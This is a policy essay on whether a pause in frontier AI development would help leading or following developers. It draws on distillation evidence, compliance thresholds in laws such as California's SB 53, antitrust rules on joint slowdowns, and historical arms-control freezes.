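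But distillation has limits, which count against the idea that Chinese laboratories mostly copy. A model much smaller than its teacher loses a lot of the teacher's ability. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a mathematics competition, while its smallest distilled version solved 28.9%. Strong reasoning also requires large-scale trial-and-error training, which a laboratory has to set up for itself. MiniMax and Zhipu used far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would have had little reason to do if they could copy the results.

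Reproducing methods is quicker than discovering them. A small academic team came close to rebuilding AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. After OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months. During a halt, followers would keep what they have already learned but lose the next discovery they could have copied, and nobody can say how soon it would have come.

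Leaders also learn from followers, since some Chinese laboratories publish their methods. A leader that had paused could adopt what others published during the pause, and would then advance faster after resuming than its own research alone would allow. AI Futures Project's estimate includes only what China would lose, so it omits this advantage for the United States.

Other evidence suggests that Kimi K3's strength doesn't come only from copying. It beat every other model, including Fable 5, in a contest for building attractive web pages, and a follower that already leads at a task has no better model to copy. It also matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently. That skill speeds up research, because faster code lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips.

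Epoch AI attributes the roughly constant lag to a roughly constant ratio of Chinese to American compute. If compute determines the pace of progress, an American halt would slow China less than AI Futures Project expects, because Chinese laboratories would keep their chips. They might even rent more computing power from American cloud companies, if those companies had idle capacity and export rules allowed it. Anthropic says distillation matters much more, but it competes with the companies it accuses of doing it.

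scaling01 tried to find distillation in the scores themselves. At some point between August and October 2025, Chinese laboratories began to improve faster on Artificial Analysis' index than American ones, and they were still doing so in July 2026, despite having fewer chips. Large-scale copying would explain that. So would training aimed at popular tests, the general ease of following a known path, or plain luck in picking the two fastest-growing laboratories, and scaling01 does not consider the method a good one.

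The evidence suggests that China's progress depends partly on the leader, but it isn't enough to determine whether China would need six months or more than a year to catch up. No frontier country has stopped development while another continued, and a government that tried it would learn the answer slowly. In the worked example, an independent follower gains 30 points in the first three months of the leader's halt, while one that owed four fifths of its progress to copying gains 25. New models appear every few months and tests disagree by more than those five points, so officials could hardly tell the two followers apart until half of the lead had gone.

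## Whether restrictions protect established firms

In the worked example, the entrant never caught up with the leader because it could not pay for a licence. People who argue that restrictions lock in the leaders assume that real rules work in much the same way, and studies of other industries give some evidence on whether they do. In AI, whether restrictions protect established firms also depends on how a law treats small developers, and on whether companies slow down because a law requires it or because they have agreed to.

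### How a firm can gain from a rule that costs it money

Suppose a rule costs each AI developer $20 million a year in testing and paperwork. That is 20 cents per subscriber for a company with 100 million subscribers and $20 per subscriber for a company with one million. If the smaller company leaves the market and the larger one can then charge $1 more a year without losing subscribers, the larger company collects an extra $100 million a year. After paying for compliance, it is $80 million a year better off than before the rule.

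The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A firm that tries to ruin a competitor by selling below cost loses money at once and may never recover it. Raising the competitor's costs is cheaper, and it can work even if the competitor stays in business but charges more or sells less. The larger firm gains if the market price rises by more than its own cost per customer, which is 20 cents here.

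American law lets AI companies lobby together for a rule that would burden smaller rivals, although it may forbid them to agree among themselves on a slower pace. The Supreme Court confirmed in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) that competitors may lobby officials together even if they intend to eliminate competition. In that case, a small mining company accused the miners' union and the large coal operators of agreeing to impose high wages on the whole industry. Higher wages added less to the large mines' costs because they relied more on machines.

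### What happened in other industries

The European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for tasks such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after enforcement began, the websites reduced their use of vendors for EU visitors by 15%. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, largely because Google and Facebook gained share. By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared in the overall market, though they persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

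In this case, some of the pressure on vendors came from their customers, because a website could reduce its own legal risk by dropping vendors it did not know well. A bank that might be liable for the AI it uses could likewise buy only from a famous laboratory, and exempting small developers from a law would not prevent that.

Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to GDPR, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Other changes in the store may explain part of this, and an app that leaves because it cannot protect its users' data is not obviously a loss. The study is also a poor guide to frontier AI, because an app can cost so little to make that a modest legal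 bill determines whether anyone makes it. The finding applies better to the many small companies that build products on AI models, if a law covers them.

The Affordable Care Act of March 2010 came closer to imposing a standstill when it restricted American hospitals owned by doctors, which critics accused of picking the most profitable patients. Doctors could keep referring Medicare patients to a hospital they partly owned only if it had doctors among its owners and a Medicare agreement by 31 December 2010. With few exceptions, hospitals that qualified could not add beds or operating rooms. In a 2016 study of Texas in *Health Affairs*, Elizabeth Plummer and William Wempe found that the law had effectively ended the creation of new doctor-owned hospitals.

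The restrictions limited the growth of existing doctor-owned hospitals but also protected them from new doctor-owned rivals. General hospitals, which the restrictions did not cover, gained more, and their trade association had supported the restrictions. The public benefit was doubtful. Daniel Blumenthal and colleagues (2015) compared 219 doctor-owned hospitals with 1,967 others and found similar costs and quality, and little sign that the doctor-owned hospitals systematically chose more profitable patients.

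A freeze on new AI models would resemble the 2010 hospital law if companies could keep selling their existing models. It might protect those companies even more than the law protected the hospitals, because AI models normally go out of date so quickly. Developers outside the rule, such as foreign ones, would be in the position of the general hospitals. A deadline announced in advance would also give companies a reason to rush their training runs, as doctors had when the law gave them nine months to get a hospital certified.

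Economists disagree about whether regulation generally holds back new firms. James Bailey and Diana Thomas, in *Regulating Away Competition* (2017), found that more heavily regulated American industries had fewer new firms between 1998 and 2011, and that large firms were less likely than small ones to close when regulation increased. Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok (2018) found that federal regulation had little or no effect on the decline in American entrepreneurship. Both papers rely on RegData, a database that counts words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations. The count doesn't distinguish trivial requirements from ruinous ones, so neither result is much help in judging the effect of a particular law.

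Entering the AI frontier is already so expensive that compliance adds little to the cost. Axios calls building AI infrastructure the most expensive bet of its kind in history. For a newcomer that must spend $1 billion on training, the $20 million rule adds 2%. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) cites the research institute RAND's view that the market for large general-purpose models has features of a natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. Others dispute that the market is too concentrated. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March that the country had at least five frontier laboratories and that they overtook one another every week. A rule could still stop one of these few contenders, but probably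 only by delaying or banning its models rather than by raising its costs.

### Whom the $500 million line spares

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. At the chip rent of $2 an hour assumed earlier, a run of that size would cost about $140 million. The law places heavier duties only on developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments, and they face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

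SB 53 exempts smaller companies less completely than Amodei claimed in August. A developer below the law's revenue threshold must still publish basic information about any model large enough to be covered, and report serious safety incidents to the state. But these duties cost little compared with the training run, so SB 53 is weak evidence that regulation locks in established firms.

*How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) notes that New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure, and that start-ups still deny that such exemptions spare them the burden. They may be right, because large customers can demand the same safety documents from every supplier, whatever the law requires. SB 53 also counts the computing power used to modify an earlier model, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a start-up that adapts another company's very large open-weight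 model.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of who can afford to comply. A laboratory with billions from investors but no products on sale falls below the revenue threshold, though its models may be as dangerous as any other laboratory's. A lagging developer that belongs to a large group gets no relief, because its affiliates' revenue counts too. For example, SpaceX's sales would count towards xAI's total.

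A firm approaching such a line has a reason to stop growing. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) showed this in France, where several costly labour rules begin at 50 employees and an unusual number of firms stay just below that size. Fast growth weakens this incentive in AI. If crossing the $500 million line costs a developer $10 million a year and it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of sales, it needs another $50 million in annual revenue to make up the loss. A developer whose revenue doubles every year would reach that level in about seven weeks. Staying under the compute threshold is a more realistic way to avoid the law, since a developer can end a training run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and improve the model by other means.

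Compliance may be most burdensome for firms that have just crossed a regulatory threshold. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), Francesco Trebbi, Miao Ben Zhang and Michael Simkovic estimated compliance costs from the wages of employees whose jobs involve regulatory work. These costs took up the largest share of the wage bill in firms with about 500 employees, and a smaller share in both smaller and larger firms. An exemption like SB 53's therefore helps entrants more than middle-sized followers, which are more likely to challenge the leaders. Legislators could phase in the duties as revenue rises, so that they don't all begin at a single threshold.

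### When a joint slowdown is a cartel

These thresholds don't matter if the leading companies agree to slow down without a law requiring it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead explains, courts judge most agreements under a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harm, but condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A court could see a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, because the companies would be promising one another not to develop or release products.

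Companies can break competition law by agreeing to hold back a technology, even if they don't discuss prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone fixes the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier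 to defend than a formal pact, but one company's failed test still halts another's work. A formal pact carries the most risk because the commitments, checks and penalties that would make it effective would also prove to a court that the companies had an agreement.

Courts may not accept safety as a defense for companies that agree to pause AI development. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) because the Sherman Act does not let an industry argue that competition itself is harmful. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored AI pause that only a failed test could trigger, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on people who never bought the product. A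 company's lawyers still have to plan for years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

The first lawsuit came on 18 September, six days after Amodei's September essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies on behalf of all paying subscribers. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them, and that slower progress makes subscriptions worth less. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. The weak point in their case is the alleged agreement, because public praise for an essay is not obviously a promise to do anything, and the essay's summary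 of its plan sets no rate of progress that a company could have accepted.

### Why some laboratories want government cover

Huamani reports that Amodei asked the government to mediate talks between the laboratories, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety. Both can be right, since companies can already do a good deal on their own, while an agreement on pace is what the law most plausibly forbids.

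Existing legal protections do not cover such an agreement. Felstead's March article notes that the statute protecting joint research between competitors expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. The antitrust agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, but Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that the answer often takes months. The article also reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, have been wary even of discussing how to detect distillation and have not discussed how to counter it. No start-ups belong to the forum. Legal uncertainty is itself a fixed cost, and start-ups have fewer lawyers to resolve it.

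Trump administration officials suspect that AI companies seeking an antitrust exemption want to keep out competitors. In April, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted America to be a giant in AI without companies colluding (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that firms seeking both regulation and an exemption were "asking for barriers to entry" (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, and Law360 reported the administration's response under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senator Josh Hawley had already said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

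The combination Ferguson identifies would protect the leaders most, because a cartel lasts only if something holds back outsiders. Felstead notes that Ferguson also opposed withdrawing the collaboration guidelines, so his objection is narrower than it sounds.

Guidance has wider support than an exemption. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to define safe harbours for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most rejected an exemption but thought guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". However, guidance would not stop private lawsuits like the subscribers' or bind state prosecutors.

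The government can also change what the companies do without letting them agree on pace. In September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Such commitments do not restrict output. Felstead's cleanest solution for limiting pace is a statute that orders developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Amodei's November outline would put speed limits into legislation, which would largely avoid the cartel problem, but the law might still raise smaller rivals' costs.

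### How to tell a safety agreement from collusion

Suppose three laboratories each spend $1 billion a year on training runs whose main purpose is to stop customers leaving for the other two. If they agree to skip these runs and no customers leave, they save $3 billion a year between them, whatever their motive. How they use that money is more informative than their motive, and an auditor can check it far more easily. If the agreement requires them to spend all of it on security and testing, they have no saving left to collude for.

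The terms of an agreement to pause also give clues to the companies' motives. Companies worried about a particular danger can name it, restrict only the work that creates it and say what evidence would let them resume. Companies that want to save money would prefer to keep the danger vague, set no end date and decide when the danger had passed. They would also have reason to punish outsiders, for instance by persuading cloud companies not to serve a developer that refused to join. A safety agreement may require outsiders to slow down too, but in that case the government should impose the limit, because the companies would profit from imposing it themselves.

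The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, would write some of these tests into law. It would let companies agree to delay or limit the development and release of AI if their only purpose was to reduce listed security risks. They would first have to tell the Justice Department which risk they meant to reduce and how far the restriction would go. In court, they would have to prove their good faith and their purpose. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction if the delay was likely to increase the listed risks overall.

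A Just Security article by advisers to the bill's sponsors argues that these safeguards make abuse highly unlikely, but the text has gaps. Companies would only have to notify the department, not wait for its approval, and the notice would stay secret, so customers and excluded rivals could not challenge its contents. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay. It states explicitly that it does not permit price-fixing, market-sharing or boycotts, but that statement covers exchanges of information, not agreements to delay, so preventing abuse of those agreements would depend mostly on the test of purpose. Publishing the notice and setting a fixed expiry date would reduce the reliance on that test.

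The list of risks also includes distillation by China and three other countries. Just Security describes how laboratories with similar new models could agree to release them only to trusted partners at first, because Chinese developers need access to just one to start copying. The bill would therefore let leading American laboratories coordinate to keep foreign competitors behind. American start-ups outside the trusted group would also have to wait for the new models.

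## What earlier arms freezes did to leaders and followers

Courts can penalise companies that unlawfully agree to slow down, but no court can make a great power keep its promises. International relations scholars call this lack of an enforcer anarchy, and they have long argued about how far it stops rivals from making deals that benefit both. Arms control offers some evidence. Governments have several times frozen part of an arms race, or tried to, and each time critics accused them of helping the wrong side.

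### Why a rival's larger gain can block a deal

The political scientist Joseph Grieco defended the pessimistic view in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). A state that may one day have to fight its partner cares about relative gains (how much it gains compared with the partner) as well as its own absolute gain. Grieco expected such a state to refuse a deal that made it better off if the partner would gain more. He expressed the value of a deal to a state as

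U = V − k(W − V),

where V is the state's own gain, W is the partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds the gap between them.

In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) gave the example of a state that expects to gain 25 units from a deal while its partner gains 60. The state subtracts the 35-unit gap, multiplied by a factor k, from its own gain. If k is 0.7, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 to the state, which narrowly accepts it. If k is 0.8, the deal is worth −3 and the state refuses. Lieshout mainly objected that Grieco had ignored what would happen without a deal. A state that expects an enemy to destroy it will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more, and a state that expects to do better alone will refuse a deal even if it would gain more than its partner.

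Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that worry about relative gains can obstruct a deal between two states but matters much less when there are more. Suppose A and B can make a deal that gives A 4 units and B 6, while C gets nothing. A falls 2 behind B but moves 4 ahead of C. If A refuses, B may make the deal with C, and A will fall behind both. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, replied that such results depend on two unstated assumptions, both inaccurate, so additional states may reduce the worry less than Snidal thought.

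In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Powell traced states' worry about relative gains to the constraints they face, notably the cost of fighting. Suppose two states each hold half of something worth 100, and a lopsided deal raises one side's chance of winning a war for all of it from 50% to 60%. War would then bring that side 60 on average, minus the cost of fighting. Since it already has 50, it gains by attacking only if fighting costs less than 10. If fighting costs more, the other side has little reason to worry about the unequal gains. In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), the political scientist Steven Miller adds that a prisoner's dilemma no longer describes the situation if one side can eliminate the other.

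Both conditions suggest that a joint slowdown would be harder to agree between the United States and China than among American laboratories. There are several laboratories, and none can conquer another. But only two countries are realistic contenders for the lead, and either might be able to use an advantage in AI with little loss to itself, for instance in cyberattacks that put none of its soldiers at risk.

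### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were racing to build capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. In November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all three stop building them at once. He wanted the limits on each navy to reflect its existing strength, including work already done on unfinished ships. His speech and detailed plan appear in Harding and Hughes (1921), *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*.

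The five-power treaty of February 1922, reprinted in *Foreign Relations of the United States* (1922), listed the capital ships each country could keep. It set a long-term ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with smaller shares for France and Italy, but left out two of the totals Hughes had proposed.

| Total tonnage for the US / Britain / Japan | American proposal | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
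| Capital ships | 500,000 / 500,000 / 300,000 | 525,000 / 525,000 / 315,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 80,000 / 80,000 / 48,000 | 135,000 / 135,000 / 81,000 |
| Cruisers and destroyers | 450,000 / 450,000 / 270,000 | no total |
| Submarines | 90,000 / 90,000 / 54,000 | no total |

Whether 60% of the American tonnage was a good deal for Japan depended on what it would have had otherwise. The United States offered to scrap 15 unfinished capital ships, on which it had already spent more than $330 million. If both countries had finished the ships they were building, Japan would have had only about half the American tonnage. Japan planned eight more ships but could hardly afford them. John Maurer, a historian at the US Naval War College, writes in *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* (The National Interest) that the navy was consuming almost a third of Japan's national budget. The navy minister,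 Katō Tomosaburō, said he was at his wit's end. He saw that mutual cuts could favour Japan by shrinking the American fleet, according to *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* (National WWII Museum).

Another admiral, Katō Kanji, judged the same ratio by what Japan would need to win a war, which Japanese planners put at 70% of the American fleet. When Japan accepted 60%, he swore that "war with America starts today!", as the historian Roger Dingman recounts in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. In return, Japan had obtained a freeze on American and British bases in much of the western Pacific, which Maurer thinks left Japan dominant there. Some retired American officers complained of the eclipse of American sea power, so some officers on each side believed the other had won.

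The competition moved to ships that the treaty did not limit in number. A cruiser could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than eight inches, but a country could build as many as it liked. Congress authorised eight large cruisers, and Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the American and Japanese navies combined. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on limits for these ships.

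In 1930 the three powers finally agreed on totals in London. The first article of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced on the naval history site NavWeaps, also postponed the building of replacement battleships until after 1936. The treaty allowed Japan 69.75% of the American tonnage in the smaller classes, but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers. Dingman explains that because the United States would build its heavy cruisers slowly, Japan would have 72.2% of the American strength in that class in 1935, and its share would then fall. Katō Kanji, by then the navy's chief of staff, fought the compromise and lost. Six weeks after Prime Minister Hamaguchi secured final approval for the treaty, a gunman shot him, and he later died of his wounds. Katō Kanji's faction gradually drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts.

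The treaty also let each navy convert two capital ships into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. Hughes had put the unfinished Akagi and Kaga on his list for scrapping, but Japan completed both as carriers, and they took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. The treaty did not limit naval aircraft, which the American plan had left out because a navy could readily adapt certain commercial planes. Hughes's naval experts had told him that capital ship tonnage was a fair measure of a navy's relative strength, but by 1941 it no longer was.

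Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would end the treaty, and called its continuation "inadmissible" in a document published by the U.S. Department of State. The newspaper report *No Ratios* says that Japan's ambassador in Washington had already proposed replacing the ratios with one upper limit for all navies. In effect, Japan wanted a limit it could build up to. A government statement carried in *Full Security* complained of Japan's "inferior ratio" and said that the existing treaties no longer gave it security. US Secretary of State Cordell Hull replied that the treaties had served all who signed them (Hull, 1934, *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*). Japan walked out of the next conference in January 1936.

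The rules therefore kept Japan behind in battleships for about fourteen years. They also saved all three governments money, and Dingman reports that most historians think they eased international tension. But they did not determine who would be stronger when they ended. American officers lacked fortified bases and were short of money, so they rethought their carriers and submarines. Japan spent heavily on the secret Yamato class, the largest battleships in the world, and neglected its defences against submarines.

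### The test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The Soviet Union announced on 31 March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. It had just finished a large series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one. American officials dismissed the offer as propaganda because accepting it at once would have halted only their own tests. By early November, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing while they negotiated a treaty. The moratorium had no inspectors. President Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, though it did not.

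The moratorium stopped only nuclear explosions. The American stockpile tripled from 7,345 warheads at the end of 1958 to 22,229 at the end of 1961, according to declassified US government figures. Scientists at Los Alamos also secretly conducted about 35 experiments that each released less fission energy than a pound of explosive. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet government later cited the French tests as a reason to resume its own, arguing that France was an American ally.

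The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb two days later and carried out more than fifty tests in just over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks, but needed almost eight months to start a new series in the atmosphere. In a broadcast on 2 March 1962, President Kennedy accused the Soviet Union of preparing in secret while it negotiated. He said that the Soviet tests had brought substantial gains, and that another series could be dangerous if the West made no further progress.

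Kennedy also thought an open society would be slower to resume testing, because it could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place. The Soviet Union had caught up in some weapon designs, but the United States still had roughly nine times as many warheads at the end of 1961, by later estimates of the Soviet stockpile. The Soviet Union gained mainly by being readier when the moratorium ended, an advantage that a leader could reduce by also preparing for it to end.

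### The 1963 test ban and China

The treaty the three powers signed in August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The parties could not agree on the inspections needed to tell small underground explosions from earthquakes, so the treaty allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border.

US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara openly presented the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty as a way to protect the American lead. He told the Senate that underground testing was harder and more expensive, and that the United States had more experience of it. He argued that restricting the Soviets to underground tests would slow their progress and prolong American technological superiority. Edward Teller, who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, opposed the treaty because he feared it would prevent the United States from learning how to defend itself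 against missiles.

On 31 July 1963, about a year before China's first nuclear test, the Chinese government called the test ban treaty "a big fraud" by which three nuclear powers hoped to consolidate their monopoly. The same rules would have affected China differently because the existing powers had already learned a great deal from tests in the open air, whereas China would have had to begin underground.

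China's suspicion had some basis. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson showed in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) that Kennedy had told his negotiator to ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about ways to stop China from getting the bomb, possibly including military action. But besides preserving a monopoly, the treaty addressed radioactive fallout, which had alarmed people around the world. More than a hundred countries signed it, most of which had no plans for a bomb.

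The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty failed to keep China from becoming a nuclear power. China refused to sign, exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and tested a hydrogen bomb less than three years later. France did not sign either and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, almost all underground. To win support in the Senate, Kennedy had promised to keep the weapons laboratories strong and ready to resume atmospheric tests. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had roughly matched the United States in long-range forces, largely by building missiles that the treaty did not limit. Any delay that underground testing caused did not preserve the overall American lead.

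### The American freeze campaign

In 1980 the American arms researcher Randall Forsberg wrote the *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft designed mainly to carry them. This would have restricted much more than the earlier agreements did. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982. A resolution supporting a freeze lost by two votes in the House of Representatives that August, and an amended one passed the following May, but the two governments never adopted a freeze.

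President Reagan argued that a nuclear freeze would help the Soviet Union. In a speech on 8 March 1983, he called the freeze "a very dangerous fraud" that would reward the Soviet military build-up and prevent the United States from replacing ageing weapons. His administration was especially worried about land-based missiles, on which the Soviet Union had more than 5,000 warheads and the United States about 2,100. Officials feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of the American missiles in their silos.

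Forsberg answered that the two sides were already roughly equal, so a freeze would preserve parity. Her supporters pointed out that the United States had more warheads on submarines and bombers, and that either country could destroy the other even after being attacked. A freeze would also stop the next generation of accurate Soviet missiles, which would pose the threat that Reagan feared. In April 1983 a commission appointed by Reagan and chaired by the retired general Brent Scowcroft reported that the weakness of the silos looked less serious in the context of all American forces. That supported part of the movement's case, although the commission still recommended building a new land-based missile, the MX.

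A freeze may not have favoured Moscow in every respect. By the later estimates of Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, the Soviet stockpile grew from about 34,000 warheads in 1982 to about 40,000 in 1986, while the American one stayed near 23,000. If both countries had stopped production in 1982, the Soviet Union would have given up more warheads. But the United States was replacing old weapons with better ones, which the totals do not show and a freeze would have prevented. Reagan's supporters also credit his build-up with bringing about the 1987 treaty that eliminated both countries' intermediate-range land-based missiles, though historians disagree about how much the build-up contributed.

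### What carries over to AI

The best-supported finding is that rivalry moves to whatever a freeze still allows. Governments turned from battleships to cruisers and carriers, from testing warheads to making them, and from testing in the atmosphere to testing underground. A ban on large AI training runs would still allow work on algorithms and data, but it could still be worthwhile. The 1963 test ban treaty, for example, greatly reduced fallout even though it did not slow the arms race much. The usefulness of a partial halt depends on whether the work it allows is less dangerous than the work it stops.

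The evidence that fixed ratios lead countries to seek new terms comes mainly from Japan. Its government accepted a smaller share when it could not afford an arms race, and rejected it once its politics and finances had changed. A standstill in AI would also fix each party's rank, and a follower that accepted its rank during a chip shortage might demand new terms when the shortage ended. Equal limits do not avoid this problem, as China's objection to the test ban shows.

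Lieshout's point about the expected alternative also helps explain these disputes. Katō Tomosaburō compared the Washington ratio with a race Japan could not afford, and Reagan compared a freeze with a build-up he had already planned. An AI company about to release a better model would likewise see a pause as a loss, even if it kept its current rank.

Arms control is a poor guide to AI in other respects. In 1922 the negotiating governments owned their fleets and could order officers to scrap ships. Frontier AI models belong to companies that compete for customers and staff, and governments would have to bind those companies by law. Kennedy's worry about idle scientists applies even more to a company that pauses, because its researchers can leave for a rival that is still developing AI.

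Stolen model parameters could also end a lead almost at once, whereas a navy that stole the plans of a battleship still had to spend years building one. The Washington treaty required navies to remove guns, ammunition and armour or engines from a condemned ship, and inspectors could have seen the result. A government could not easily prove that it had destroyed a model, because it might delete one copy and keep others.

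Software is harder to count than ships, and Japan managed to hide the size and firepower even of its Yamato-class battleships. Chips are the nearest equivalent to a fleet, but the same chips can train a new model or serve customers. A similar problem led the Americans to leave aircraft out of their 1921 plan.

AI development may also move too quickly for a treaty like the earlier arms freezes. The Washington negotiators took about three months to reach an agreement, and their governments did not finish ratifying it until August 1923, eighteen months after signing. If two governments took that long to bring a standstill into force today, a follower four to eight months behind, as AI Futures Project judged China to be, could pass the leader's original level before the rule began. The leader would also have a strong reason to press ahead in the meantime.

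## Who gains under each kind of halt

The Washington treaty held Japan back in battleships but left it free to build naval aircraft. A halt in AI would also favour different parties depending on what it limited. It could cap the capability of models, the speed of each developer's progress, or the compute used for research, or it could require a licence for each advance. The results differ for the leader, a close follower a few months behind, a distant follower a year or more behind, and an entrant with no model of its own.

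### Limits on level

A one-sided pause stops frontier training in a single country. It is the easiest halt to check, because the government has legal power over every company involved. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after the United States stopped, half the time the AI Futures Project expects. A close follower abroad therefore gains most. Among domestic companies, the pause works like a standstill, because they all have to stop. If the United States paused, Anthropic would lose ground to China's Moonshot AI but keep its lead over xAI.

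If China joined an American pause, countries behind them both could still catch up. Scher and colleagues think a halt by the United States and China alone would last a couple of years before someone else reached their level. A distant follower in a third country would gain most from this joint halt, but little from a pause by the United States alone, which China could exploit first.

To enforce a standstill, inspectors need to know how capable each party's models were at the start, including unreleased ones. Developers would have a reason to exaggerate, since a higher declared level leaves them more room to improve afterwards. Governments can avoid measuring capability if they reserve all chips for serving customers rather than training. The leader then keeps the best model on the market. The close follower loses its chance to overtake, the distant follower stays far behind, and the entrant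 has to rent or download someone else's model. Companies with many customers can put their training chips to paid use, while a laboratory without a popular product has to leave them idle.

A ceiling lets those below it rise. The strictest detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, who work there, divides new training runs by the number of operations they use:

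- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without asking.

Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a hidden cluster of that size could break the approval rule by reaching 10²² operations in 18 days, but it would need almost five years to reach 10²⁴ and break the outright ban.

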